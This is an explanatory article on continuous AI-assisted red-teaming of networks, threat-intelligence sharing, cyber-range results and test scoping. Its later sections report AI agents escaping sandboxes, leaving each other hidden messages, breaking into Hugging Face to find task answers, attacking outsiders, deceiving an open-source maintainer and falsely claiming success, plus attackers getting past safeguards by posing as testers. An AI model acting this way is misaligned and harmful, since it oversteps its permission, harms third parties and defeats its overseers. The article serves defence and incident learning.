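# Continuous red-teaming against AI-assisted attackers, and sharing threat intelligence between organisations

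## What is tested, what is shared, and why testing must repeat

In computer security, a red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its systems as a real attacker would, to show where its defences fail. The targets are ordinary systems, such as web servers, databases, office networks and the software that runs on them. Until recently red teams consisted of people, but they can now include AI agents, which are AI models that act over many steps and use tools such as a command line. Continuous red-teaming means running these attacks repeatedly throughout the year instead of holding an occasional exercise. Organisations also warn one another about the weaknesses they find and the attackers they encounter.

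Continuous red-teaming and threat-intelligence sharing are older than AI, but AI has made them urgent. In May 2026 the UK's finance ministry, central bank and financial regulator issued a joint statement about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They judged that the models' cyber abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at higher speed and lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). An attacker can use such a model to search a bank's network for weaknesses. The bank can do the same through continuous red-teaming, in the hope of finding them before an attacker does.

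### One intrusion

The basic terms are easiest to learn from an example, even one that doesn't involve AI. In July 2024, attackers broke into the network of a large US federal agency. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped clean up and later published an account of the attack.

The attackers got in through GeoServer, an open-source program for publishing maps and geographic data on the web. On 30 June 2024, a vulnerability in GeoServer became public. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. This one let anyone who could reach a GeoServer over the internet make it run any command, without logging in. Eleven days later the attackers, who had found the agency's server with an off-the-shelf scanner, sent it input that the program treated as code. A working method of taking advantage of a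 vulnerability is called an exploit. From the first server they downloaded more tools, guessed passwords by brute force, and moved on to a web server and then a database server. On 24 July they used the same vulnerability to enter a second GeoServer.

A patch, which is a software change that removes a vulnerability, would have kept the attackers out of both servers, but the agency had not installed it. (A flaw that has no patch yet is called a zero-day.) On 15 July CISA had added the flaw to its public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, which sets federal agencies a deadline for repair. That deadline had not passed when the attackers broke into the second server on 24 July, so the agency was still within the rules.

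The organisation noticed the attackers on 31 July, after three weeks, when security software on the database server flagged a suspicious file. The same software had flagged activity on the first GeoServer on 15 July, but nobody had looked at the alert.

CISA published two network addresses from which the attackers had controlled the machines, and the fingerprints of seven malicious files (short codes computed from the files' contents). Each of these is an indicator, a specific trace by which another organisation can recognise the same attackers. CISA also described the attackers' methods step by step. Indicators and descriptions of methods together make up threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their tools and their habits that helps others detect or stop them.

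### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

The agency could have tested itself in several ways, and they would have taught it different things.

A vulnerability scan is the cheapest kind of test. The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition* describes it as running well-established automated tools, usually on a regular schedule, and reporting the flaws they find without exploiting them. A scan in the first week of July, with an up-to-date list of flaws, would probably have flagged both GeoServers, but it would not have shown how far an intruder could get from there.

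A penetration test answers that, because the testers actually try to break in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects several definitions in its glossary entry *penetration testing*. In the most widely used, assessors "typically working under specific constraints" attempt to defeat a system's security features. Time is nearly always one of the constraints. The testers spend a week or two looking for as many ways in as they can, then write a report. According to another definition in the entry, most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. The route from map server to guessed password to database is one such combination.

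A red team also tests the defenders. Under NIST's definition, which Pentest Simplified's *red team* reproduces, it emulates a potential adversary and demonstrates both the impact of successful attacks and "what works for the defenders". Red teams exist to discover failings like the unread alert of 15 July and another that CISA reports. The agency had not rehearsed its incident plan for a long time, and it found out only during the emergency that CISA could not install monitoring tools until a change-control board had agreed.

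TechTarget's *red teaming* notes that people often use "pen testing" and "red teaming" interchangeably. It is safer to check whether the testers exploited the weaknesses they found, and whether the defenders knew about the test in advance, than to rely on the label.

### The other meaning of red-teaming

A worse source of confusion is that "red-teaming" means something different in AI development than in computer security. *What does AI red-teaming actually mean*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces the term to Cold War military simulations, in which the enemy side was red and the home side blue. Computer security adopted the term, and AI developers later borrowed it from there. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to "red-team" eight language models. They didn't have to break into anything, only to coax the models into behaving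 badly, for instance by confidently giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. CSET notes that some experts would prefer to call this stress testing.

Much of this work is now automatic. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model generates probing inputs, a second model (the target) responds, and a third judges the responses. That arrangement tests an AI model, whereas the red-teaming discussed here uses AI to test a web server or a company's network by attacking it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, makes the same distinction between agents used for security work and agents that are themselves attacked. The two overlap when a company installs an AI agent on its network, because an intruder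 might subvert that agent like any other software.

Nie and colleagues also explain why agents are suited to attacking networks. A language model on its own returns one response to one prompt, while an agent works in a loop. It observes the current state (a scanner's output, for example), chooses an action, carries it out, and reasons about the result before choosing the next. Human attackers have always worked in much the same way, with most attempts failing and each failure suggesting what to try next.

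### The cycle

Finding a vulnerability does not protect anyone by itself. *Frontier AI*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ), places discovery within a larger process that includes setting priorities and managing patches. The full process for an organisation that tests itself with AI and warns others is as follows.

1. Choose an attacker to imitate: a criminal gang with a free AI model, perhaps, or a foreign intelligence service with something better.
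2. Test, by letting people or agents attack within agreed limits.
3. Confirm that each reported weakness is real and that an attacker could use it. AI models produce plausible reports of flaws that do not exist.
4. Fix it, by writing a patch or correcting a setting.
5. Tell the others who have the same weakness, or who face the same attacker.
6. Install the fix on every machine that needs it.
7. Test again.

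Writing a patch and installing it are separate steps because different people usually do them. In the GeoServer case, the flaw was already known and a patch existed, but the agency failed at step six, installing it. A better red team would have helped only if its report had led somebody to update the servers.

### Why one test is not enough

The most familiar reason for testing again is that the system changes. Staff add machines, open connections and alter settings, and any of these can undo a protection that worked last month. Some rules already account for this. Payment-card companies separate the part of their network that holds card data from the rest, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* explains that service providers must test this separation with simulated attacks at least every six months and after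 any change to it.

The number of known flaws in a system can grow even when nobody has changed it. A GeoServer that passed a scan on 29 June 2024 would have failed the same scan a few days later, once the scanner's makers had added the new flaw to their list. Old flaws also persist, and inside the agency's network the attackers tried a tool for a Linux vulnerability from 2016. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects the number of known flaws to grow quickly. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, he writes that software makers have put off repairs for years and that skilled people using AI can now exploit the resulting backlog "at scale and at pace". He expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates that every organisation will have to install.

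The last reason is specific to periods of fast progress in AI, when attackers can become more capable even though the system and the list of its publicly known flaws have not changed.

To see why this makes an annual test go stale, suppose we could rank every flaw in a system by the skill needed to find and use it. At best, a test by a team of skill *T* removes the flaws that need skill *T* or less. An attacker of skill *A* can then get in only through a flaw that needs more skill than *T* but no more than *A*. On the day of the test, *A* may well be below *T*, in which case the organisation is safe from that attacker. If *A* rises past *T* during the following year, the attacker can use flaws that were previously out of reach, even though the code has not changed. This is a simplification, because skill is not a single scale and a test with a deadline will miss some flaws that its team had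 the skill to find. Those missed flaws make the annual test less protective still, since even a weaker attacker might use them.

Daniel Fabian, who heads Google's red teams, offers one estimate of how fast *A* is climbing. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026), he expects open-weight models to match the cyber abilities of August 2026's frontier models within six to twelve months. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so a criminal can strip out its safeguards. If Fabian is right, a company that tested itself in August 2026 against the best model then available should expect criminals to have an equally capable one by the next annual test, and possibly half a year sooner. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, is more pessimistic. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, it considers it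 "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors lag the frontier by many months. It points to researchers who used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of the discoveries made by Mythos, a frontier model from Anthropic. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has shown that it exists. Fabian also concedes that there is little firm intelligence yet on what real attackers are building.

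Current testing schedules look slow against these estimates. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Vulnerability management* requires financial firms in the state to have a penetration test at least once a year. Financial firms in the European Union must test critical systems at least once a year and after larger changes, according to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator. Only firms that their regulators class as critical must undergo a more realistic "threat-led" test. That test is required every three years, and three years ago no AI model could do what the British authorities described in May.

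In the annex to *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs) warn that attackers with AI adapt quickly and can exploit the gaps between scheduled checks, so annual penetration tests may be insufficient. They advise firms to test more often and to move towards continuous monitoring "when possible". The annex gives examples and imposes no new duties. The ESAs do not compare firms that test yearly with firms that test continuously, so the case for continuous testing currently rests more on reasoning like this than on evidence of breaches prevented.

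Running the same scanner every night covers changes to the system and, if someone keeps the scanner's list of known flaws current, newly published flaws. It doesn't test whether the system can withstand a cleverer attacker. For that, the organisation has to keep replacing the attacker it tests with, so it should reconsider the choice of attacker in every testing cycle.

More testing also means more repairs, so it helps little if an organisation finds flaws faster than it can fix them, and rushing the repairs is risky. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, describes this problem in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026). Firms normally check a patch before installing it, in case it breaks something. If too many critical patches arrive at once, firms must either stay exposed while they check each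 one or skip some checks and risk an outage.

### Two kinds of sharing

In July 2026, Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, wrote to the heads of the large euro-area banks. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she suggests secure ways for banks to exchange "vulnerabilities, threat intelligence, defensive strategies and remediation approaches". The first two, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence, fail in different ways.

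Until a fix is in place, a good description of a vulnerability helps attackers as much as defenders, and AI shortens the step from description to working exploit. In coordinated disclosure, the finder therefore tells whoever can repair the flaw, keeps quiet for an agreed period called an embargo, and then tells the public. The information is of little use to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, but that takes a long time, and the GeoServer attackers struck during it.

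Information about attackers loses value if the attackers learn of it. A gang that sees its network address on a public list can rent another. The information also loses value more slowly with age. When CISA published its indicators in 2025, a year after the intrusion, it warned that some of the addresses might by then be in legitimate use and advised readers to investigate before blocking them. Still, a leak of this kind does not give anyone a new way to break in. The usual argument for sharing is that both sides gain. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), the standard US government reference, states that organisations which share can improve their own security as well as that of others.

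AI may shorten the useful life of an indicator. Attackers who spent months on a tool used to worry about "burning" it, meaning using it so often that defenders learned to recognise it. Fabian expects them to worry less now that AI makes new tools easy to build.

A single incident can call for both kinds of sharing. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a web-based administration tool. SecurityWeek reports that Google worked with the tool's maker to prevent the mass attack that the gang seemed to be planning. The maker needed to know exactly where the flaw was, but Google told the public about the incident without naming the tool or the gang.

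### Who takes part

No single organisation can carry out the whole cycle. *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*, a notice from Malta's financial regulator (MFSA), cites the European Systemic Risk Board's list of those who must act together: AI providers, software providers, security firms, open-source maintainers, financial institutions and public authorities. The list also applies to other sectors if "financial institutions" is widened to every organisation that runs software.

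Software makers write patches for their own products. For open-source software, that work falls to maintainers, many of them unpaid, who look after a project and decide which changes go into it. Operators, such as banks, hospitals and water companies, run the software, and usually only they can install a fix on their machines. Security firms test on behalf of operators and see attacks across many clients, so they are a main source of threat intelligence. AI developers decide who gets the strongest models and when. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the leading American developers at first showed their new models in spring 2026 only to trusted companies and government bodies, to give defenders some time to prepare.

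Governments set the rules, maintain public lists of flaws that attackers are exploiting, and can press the firms they supervise to act. Buch, for example, required each bank to submit a plan of action by 31 October 2026. CSIS also wants the US government to act as a clearinghouse that ranks vulnerabilities by urgency and passes on guidance. It wants Congress to fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which run much of the software at risk and have the fewest people to repair it.

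## Choosing the attacker to test against

The cycle begins with choosing an attacker, and "a criminal with AI" is too vague to test against. Two teams could test the same bank with the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one gave the model an employee's password and a week to work, while the other gave it no password and an afternoon. For another team to be able to repeat the test, the description of the attacker has to state the model, the harness, the computing budget, the starting access and the goal.

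A more capable model finds more weaknesses, but who has access to it also matters. Developers run closed models on their own computers, so they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers, none of which they can do with an open-weight model.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A capable model with a poor harness may lose track of which passwords it has already tried. A red team can build its harness in stages. Fabian suggests automating one piece of the usual manual exercise, such as mapping the network, and adding another piece each time. Eventually a coordinating program can connect the pieces into a full attack.

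Testers usually measure the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its short hacking exercises and up to 100 million in its simulated networks. Even 100 million is probably too few to show what recent models can do, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A red team that stops its agent early will therefore underestimate an attacker who can pay for a longer run.

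The attacker may start with just an internet connection, or with a stolen password or control of a machine already inside the network. Starting inside skips the break-in, which makes sense for a company that assumes an employee will eventually open a malicious attachment. The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. An extortion gang wants to encrypt as many machines as it can, while a spy may want to copy one research folder unnoticed, so a network may stop the gang but not the spy.

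### What the strongest models have done

AISI's best-known results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate parts of a network). Its designers planted a chain of weaknesses that takes 32 steps to follow, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model being tested starts with a foothold in the network.

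No model had completed The Last Ones before spring 2026. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs. In three of ten runs, it also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial controls, which no earlier model had completed.

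AISI uses the short exercises to track how models improve over time. For each exercise, it measures or estimates how long a human expert would take, then works out the length of task at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, task length grows about sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, and AISI could no longer measure them properly because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six of those tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so estimates at that length rest on little data.

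AISI expected its hardest range, Zero Energy, to last longer. It spent five months designing, building and securing a network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its architecture, and nobody deliberately planted a route in. The corporate, management and research parts each have their own system of Windows accounts. Machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run security software, and administrators use a dedicated workstation.

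Each model, acting as the attacker, started on a machine that had standard hacking tools and was connected to the network, but it had no login. Its goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI told the models only this objective.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original research. They formed hypotheses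 about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen any of this in its earlier ranges.

These numbers have several limits. The most important is that Zero Energy ran automated security software but had no person or AI system watching for alerts and responding to them. The result therefore doesn't show whether a security team would have caught the intruder during those 15 hours.

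A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them disguise their connections as internal. They could then reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what a model can do from a foothold than of whether it can get one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

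Some of the range's protections were weaker than a careful company's. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that shields login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent updates. But the range had no cloud services, no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that make most corporate networks easier to enter.

AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), so a criminal with an ordinary account would get less help. OpenAI reports that, in its own set of attempts to persuade the model to give forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

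Other choices in the test limited the models' performance. AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve on them.

The testing firm Irregular got less alarming results in a separate test of GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded in every network attack exercise, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". The findings of the two tests can both be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had gaps. A company can't infer from either test how its own network would fare, so it has reason to run its own test.

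### Who attacks with agents

The ranges show what an attacker could do. To choose a realistic attacker, a red team also needs to know what attackers are doing, and the record of that is shorter.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The hackers got past the safeguards by telling the model that it was helping a security firm with a legitimate test. The agent sometimes reported that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

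The expected surge in attacks did not come for most of 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates by September, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Organisations in several sectors had reported intruders using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are harnesses designed for red teams that criminals have adopted.

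The most prominent framework is Artex. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), it was reportedly behind an October intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC named five other frameworks and attributes the rise in AI-driven attacks to the frameworks' wide availability, combined with cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones.

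According to the same announcement, none of the weaknesses that the intruders exploited was new, and the NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though that could change if someone builds a stealthier one. Irregular's tests similarly showed little progress in evading detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of those exercises and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra was markedly better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

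Fabian expects high-volume criminals to adopt AI agents first, because being detected matters much less to them than to some other attackers. A group that has spent months getting into one particular ministry may lose both its access and its expensive tools if an unpredictable agent trips an alarm. Ransomware gangs, and the brokers who break into networks and sell the access, depend on volume. If an attempt costs $50 and one in twenty leads to a ransom, the nineteen failures hardly matter.

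Fabian's distinction is better read as one between ways of working than between criminals and governments. The hackers in the Anthropic case apparently worked for a state, but they attacked about thirty organisations at once and accepted failure at most of them, as a high-volume group would. The distinction is still a forecast, and a careful group that used agents well would be the least likely to appear in any statistics.

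Most organisations should first imitate a fast, cheap attacker that does little to avoid detection. A hospital might give this attacker the best open-weight model available, a public framework such as Artex, and 200 million tokens per attempt. The attacker would start from the internet with one leaked staff password and try to gain administrator rights over the patient-records system. A defence contractor should also test against a stealthier team of experienced people who direct the strongest model they can get and stop whenever an action might raise an alert.

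### The lag between closed and open-weight models

The hospital's attacker will change because open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones. AISI estimates the lag by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches, then counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the 4-month and 7-month figures come from different tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short exercises as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has few cyber ranges.

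AISI's newest estimate, from December 2026, is that the gap between open-weight and closed frontier models has "broadly held". AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with a closed model that represents the frontier of June 2026. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the gap at about four and a half months and gives the results on three cyber ranges.

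| Range | Design | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Small company with antivirus and baseline protections; 23 planted steps, starting inside | 3 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| Doing Life Advanced | Similar, but better patched; starts outside, facing one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 runs | None; best run reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | No planted route | None of 12 runs | None of 12 runs |

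Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. With so few runs, the small differences may be due to chance, and again nobody was defending the networks. AISI did not have to remove any safeguards, because Kimi refused none of the tasks.

The four-and-a-half-month interval ends with Kimi's October release on Moonshot's own service. The weights came out in November, so an attacker who wanted a private copy had to wait closer to five months.

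The lag may also be longer for some skills than for others. When NIST tested the earlier Kimi K3 on writing exploits, none of its 41 attempts produced one that would let an attacker run code of their choice on the target. The most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 attempts on average. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. AISI's comparison did not cover exploit development. Five months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag for moving through a network by known methods, but a less certain one for discovering new ways in.

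Some attackers can use a frontier model as soon as it goes on sale, because they buy access from an illegal reseller or use prompts to get past a closed model's safeguards, as the hackers of 2025 did.

The lag gives everyone else advance notice. A company with permission to use the newest closed model for security work can test itself today against roughly the attacks that any competent criminal will be able to carry out in about five months. According to Faisal, AISI thinks that during 2027 open-weight models are likely to match today's best closed models, which include the two that solved Zero Energy.

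### Working out the time to spare

How much of this notice a defender can use is a matter of subtraction:

*time to spare = lag − delay in getting access to the model − time to fix*

Suppose an open-weight model will match a new closed model five months after the closed model's release. A company that waits one month for access to the closed model, then takes three months to find and repair the weaknesses in its own systems, finishes with one month to spare. If the lag is four months and the work takes four, the same one-month wait makes the company a month late. During that month, anyone with the open-weight model can exploit flaws the company already knows about.

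The delay depends partly on the developers. OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 with fewer cyber refusals only to security users vetted through its Daybreak programme. Even a company that has been admitted loses time when a model refuses a legitimate test. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) warns that the burden increasingly restrictive models place on security teams hampers them while they respond to live incidents.

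The delay can also be negative, as it was for the trusted companies that got new models before release in spring 2026. A company that gets a model one month before release has a delay of minus one month, and in the four-month example it would finish a month early instead of a month late. Small organisations seldom get early access, so the same lag leaves them less time to prepare.

The time to fix should run from the first test to the last important repair. An average is misleading because one unpatched server may be all the attacker needs. A bank that repairs most flaws in two weeks but needs five months to replace an old payment system should use five months in the calculation for that system. The replacement will be late under any current estimate of the lag except the longest, so the system needs other protection in the meantime, such as being disconnected from the internet.

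The lag is the least certain term, because nobody can measure it for a particular closed model until an open-weight one has caught up. With a delay of one month and a fixing time of three months, AISI's July range of 4 to 7 months leaves zero to three months to spare. It is prudent to plan for a 4-month lag. The calculation also leaves out the time criminals need to start using a new model, though ready-made frameworks have probably made that short.

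### When to test again

Changes in the attacker or the system are a better guide to when to retest than the calendar, and a new model is the clearest trigger. If a company with Zero Energy's network had tested it in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, every run would have failed, and the company might have assumed it was safe until the following summer. GPT-6 Astra would have broken into the same network later that year. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside AISI's results, drew a similar lesson for real organisations, arguing that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". An update to an existing model can also be a reason to retest, since a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was enough to complete Cooling Tower for the first time.

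Organisations should test with both new closed models and new open-weight models, but for different purposes. A test with a new closed model shows which weaknesses will matter in a few months and prompts a new estimate of how long defenders have to fix them. Once an open-weight model catches up, criminals can run the attack and the time to prepare is over, so the test should check that the repairs hold against it.

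A new harness can matter as much as a new model. Artex gave criminals a working attack system for models they could already download. A red team should therefore retest when a framework like Artex spreads, or when the team greatly improves its own harness, even if the model has not changed.

The remaining trigger is a large change to the system, such as a merger with another company's network, a move to a new cloud provider or a new way for staff to log in. The old attacker is good enough for a first check, because the aim is to find out whether the change has opened a route that used to be closed.

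Frontier models now appear every few months, and most security teams couldn't keep up with a full exercise for each. The computing for a successful run costs only $42 or $168, which is little compared with the cost of the staff who prepare the test and read its results. A workable compromise is to set up a fixed test on a copy of the network, repeat it with every notable new model or harness, and bring in the staff when the agent gets further than the last one did.

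## Setting limits before an AI agent attacks a real system

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries unless the owner has agreed to it, so a red-team exercise starts with written permission that sets out what the testers may do. Human testers mostly stay within those limits because they can lose their jobs or be prosecuted if they don't, but an AI agent faces neither risk. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic are all experienced at testing such agents, yet during 2026 each discovered that its agents had acted against outsiders who had not given permission.

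### Permission and scope

Suppose a hospital wants to test its patient-records system. The hospital owns the records, but a cloud company may own the servers, a software firm may run the appointment-booking service, and an outside laboratory may send in results over a permanent connection. The hospital can give permission only for what it owns, so it needs written authorisation from each of the others, stating the dates, the systems and the network addresses the attack will come from. Large cloud companies publish standing rules on which tests their customers may run, but the hospital will usually have to ask smaller suppliers.

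Asking the laboratory for permission can make the test less realistic. If the laboratory refuses, the test has to leave out its connection to the hospital, which may be the route a real intruder would choose. But asking also prevents the laboratory from losing a day's work to an attack it didn't know about, and the hospital from having to explain the attack to the police.

The hospital then lists the permitted targets and actions and forbids everything else. A list of prohibitions works badly because nobody can foresee everything an agent might try. The hospital might let the agent read one fake patient record, planted for the purpose, but not open real files, delete anything or send messages to staff. Reaching the fake record shows that an attacker could get to patient records, without exposing a real one. The test will not show how the hospital would cope if a gang encrypted its machines.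 The ban on messages also rules out tricking an employee, a common way in, though starting the agent with a staff password partly makes up for this.

The hospital must also choose whether the agent attacks the live system or a copy. The agent can break things on a copy without delaying anyone's surgery, but the copy contains only what its builders knew about.

### Access, records and a way to stop

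The agent should get accounts created for the test, with no more rights than the imitated attacker would have, and the accounts should expire when the test ends. To protect everyone else on the internet, equipment that the agent cannot reconfigure should block every connection except those to listed addresses. This makes the agent weaker than real attackers, who look things up and download tools as they go. The team can load the likely tools in advance, though it will not think of all of them.

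Keeping complete logs barely reduces realism, as long as the defenders being tested can't read them. The logs should record every command and its result, plus any reasoning the model writes down, and be stored where the agent can't alter them. Without these logs, the hospital would not know what to repair afterwards or whom to warn.

Someone also has to be able to stop the run without first asking a manager. That person will sometimes end a run just as it becomes informative, but stopping too late can do much greater harm to an outsider. The typical successful run on AISI's hardest range lasted 15 hours, and a run that long needs several people working in shifts.

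The last preparation, which does not weaken the test, is a plan for telling outsiders if the agent reaches them. The plan lists contact names and telephone numbers, who will call, and what the victim will need to know first, such as which passwords to change.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could find and exploit vulnerabilities. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox meant to be sealed off from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work.

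The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach it through an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents in separate runs also used this service to leave each other messages. They worked out that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. OpenAI found that impossible tasks had encouraged this behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

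OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. The responders rebuilt the service, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

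Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to connect the break-in to the evaluation, and on 20 July they told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation.

OpenAI has since put high-risk work inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the physical one), behind two independent layers of network controls. Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and can page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI, these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that claim benefits from hindsight. In June, people received an alert and decided to carry on. The 30-minute rule therefore looks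 like the more important change, because it makes stopping the default.

### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, which meant they could reach outside systems without having to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well.

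In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the maintainer who had to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

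This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then told GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and contacted others affected. It now requires a justification for internet access. It is also adding controls over which addresses an agent can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse likewise says that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

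AISI will also check that each task has a solution within the rules. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was none. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation. AISI also concedes that an open connection was an acceptable risk with earlier models and that it was slow to reconsider as models improved.

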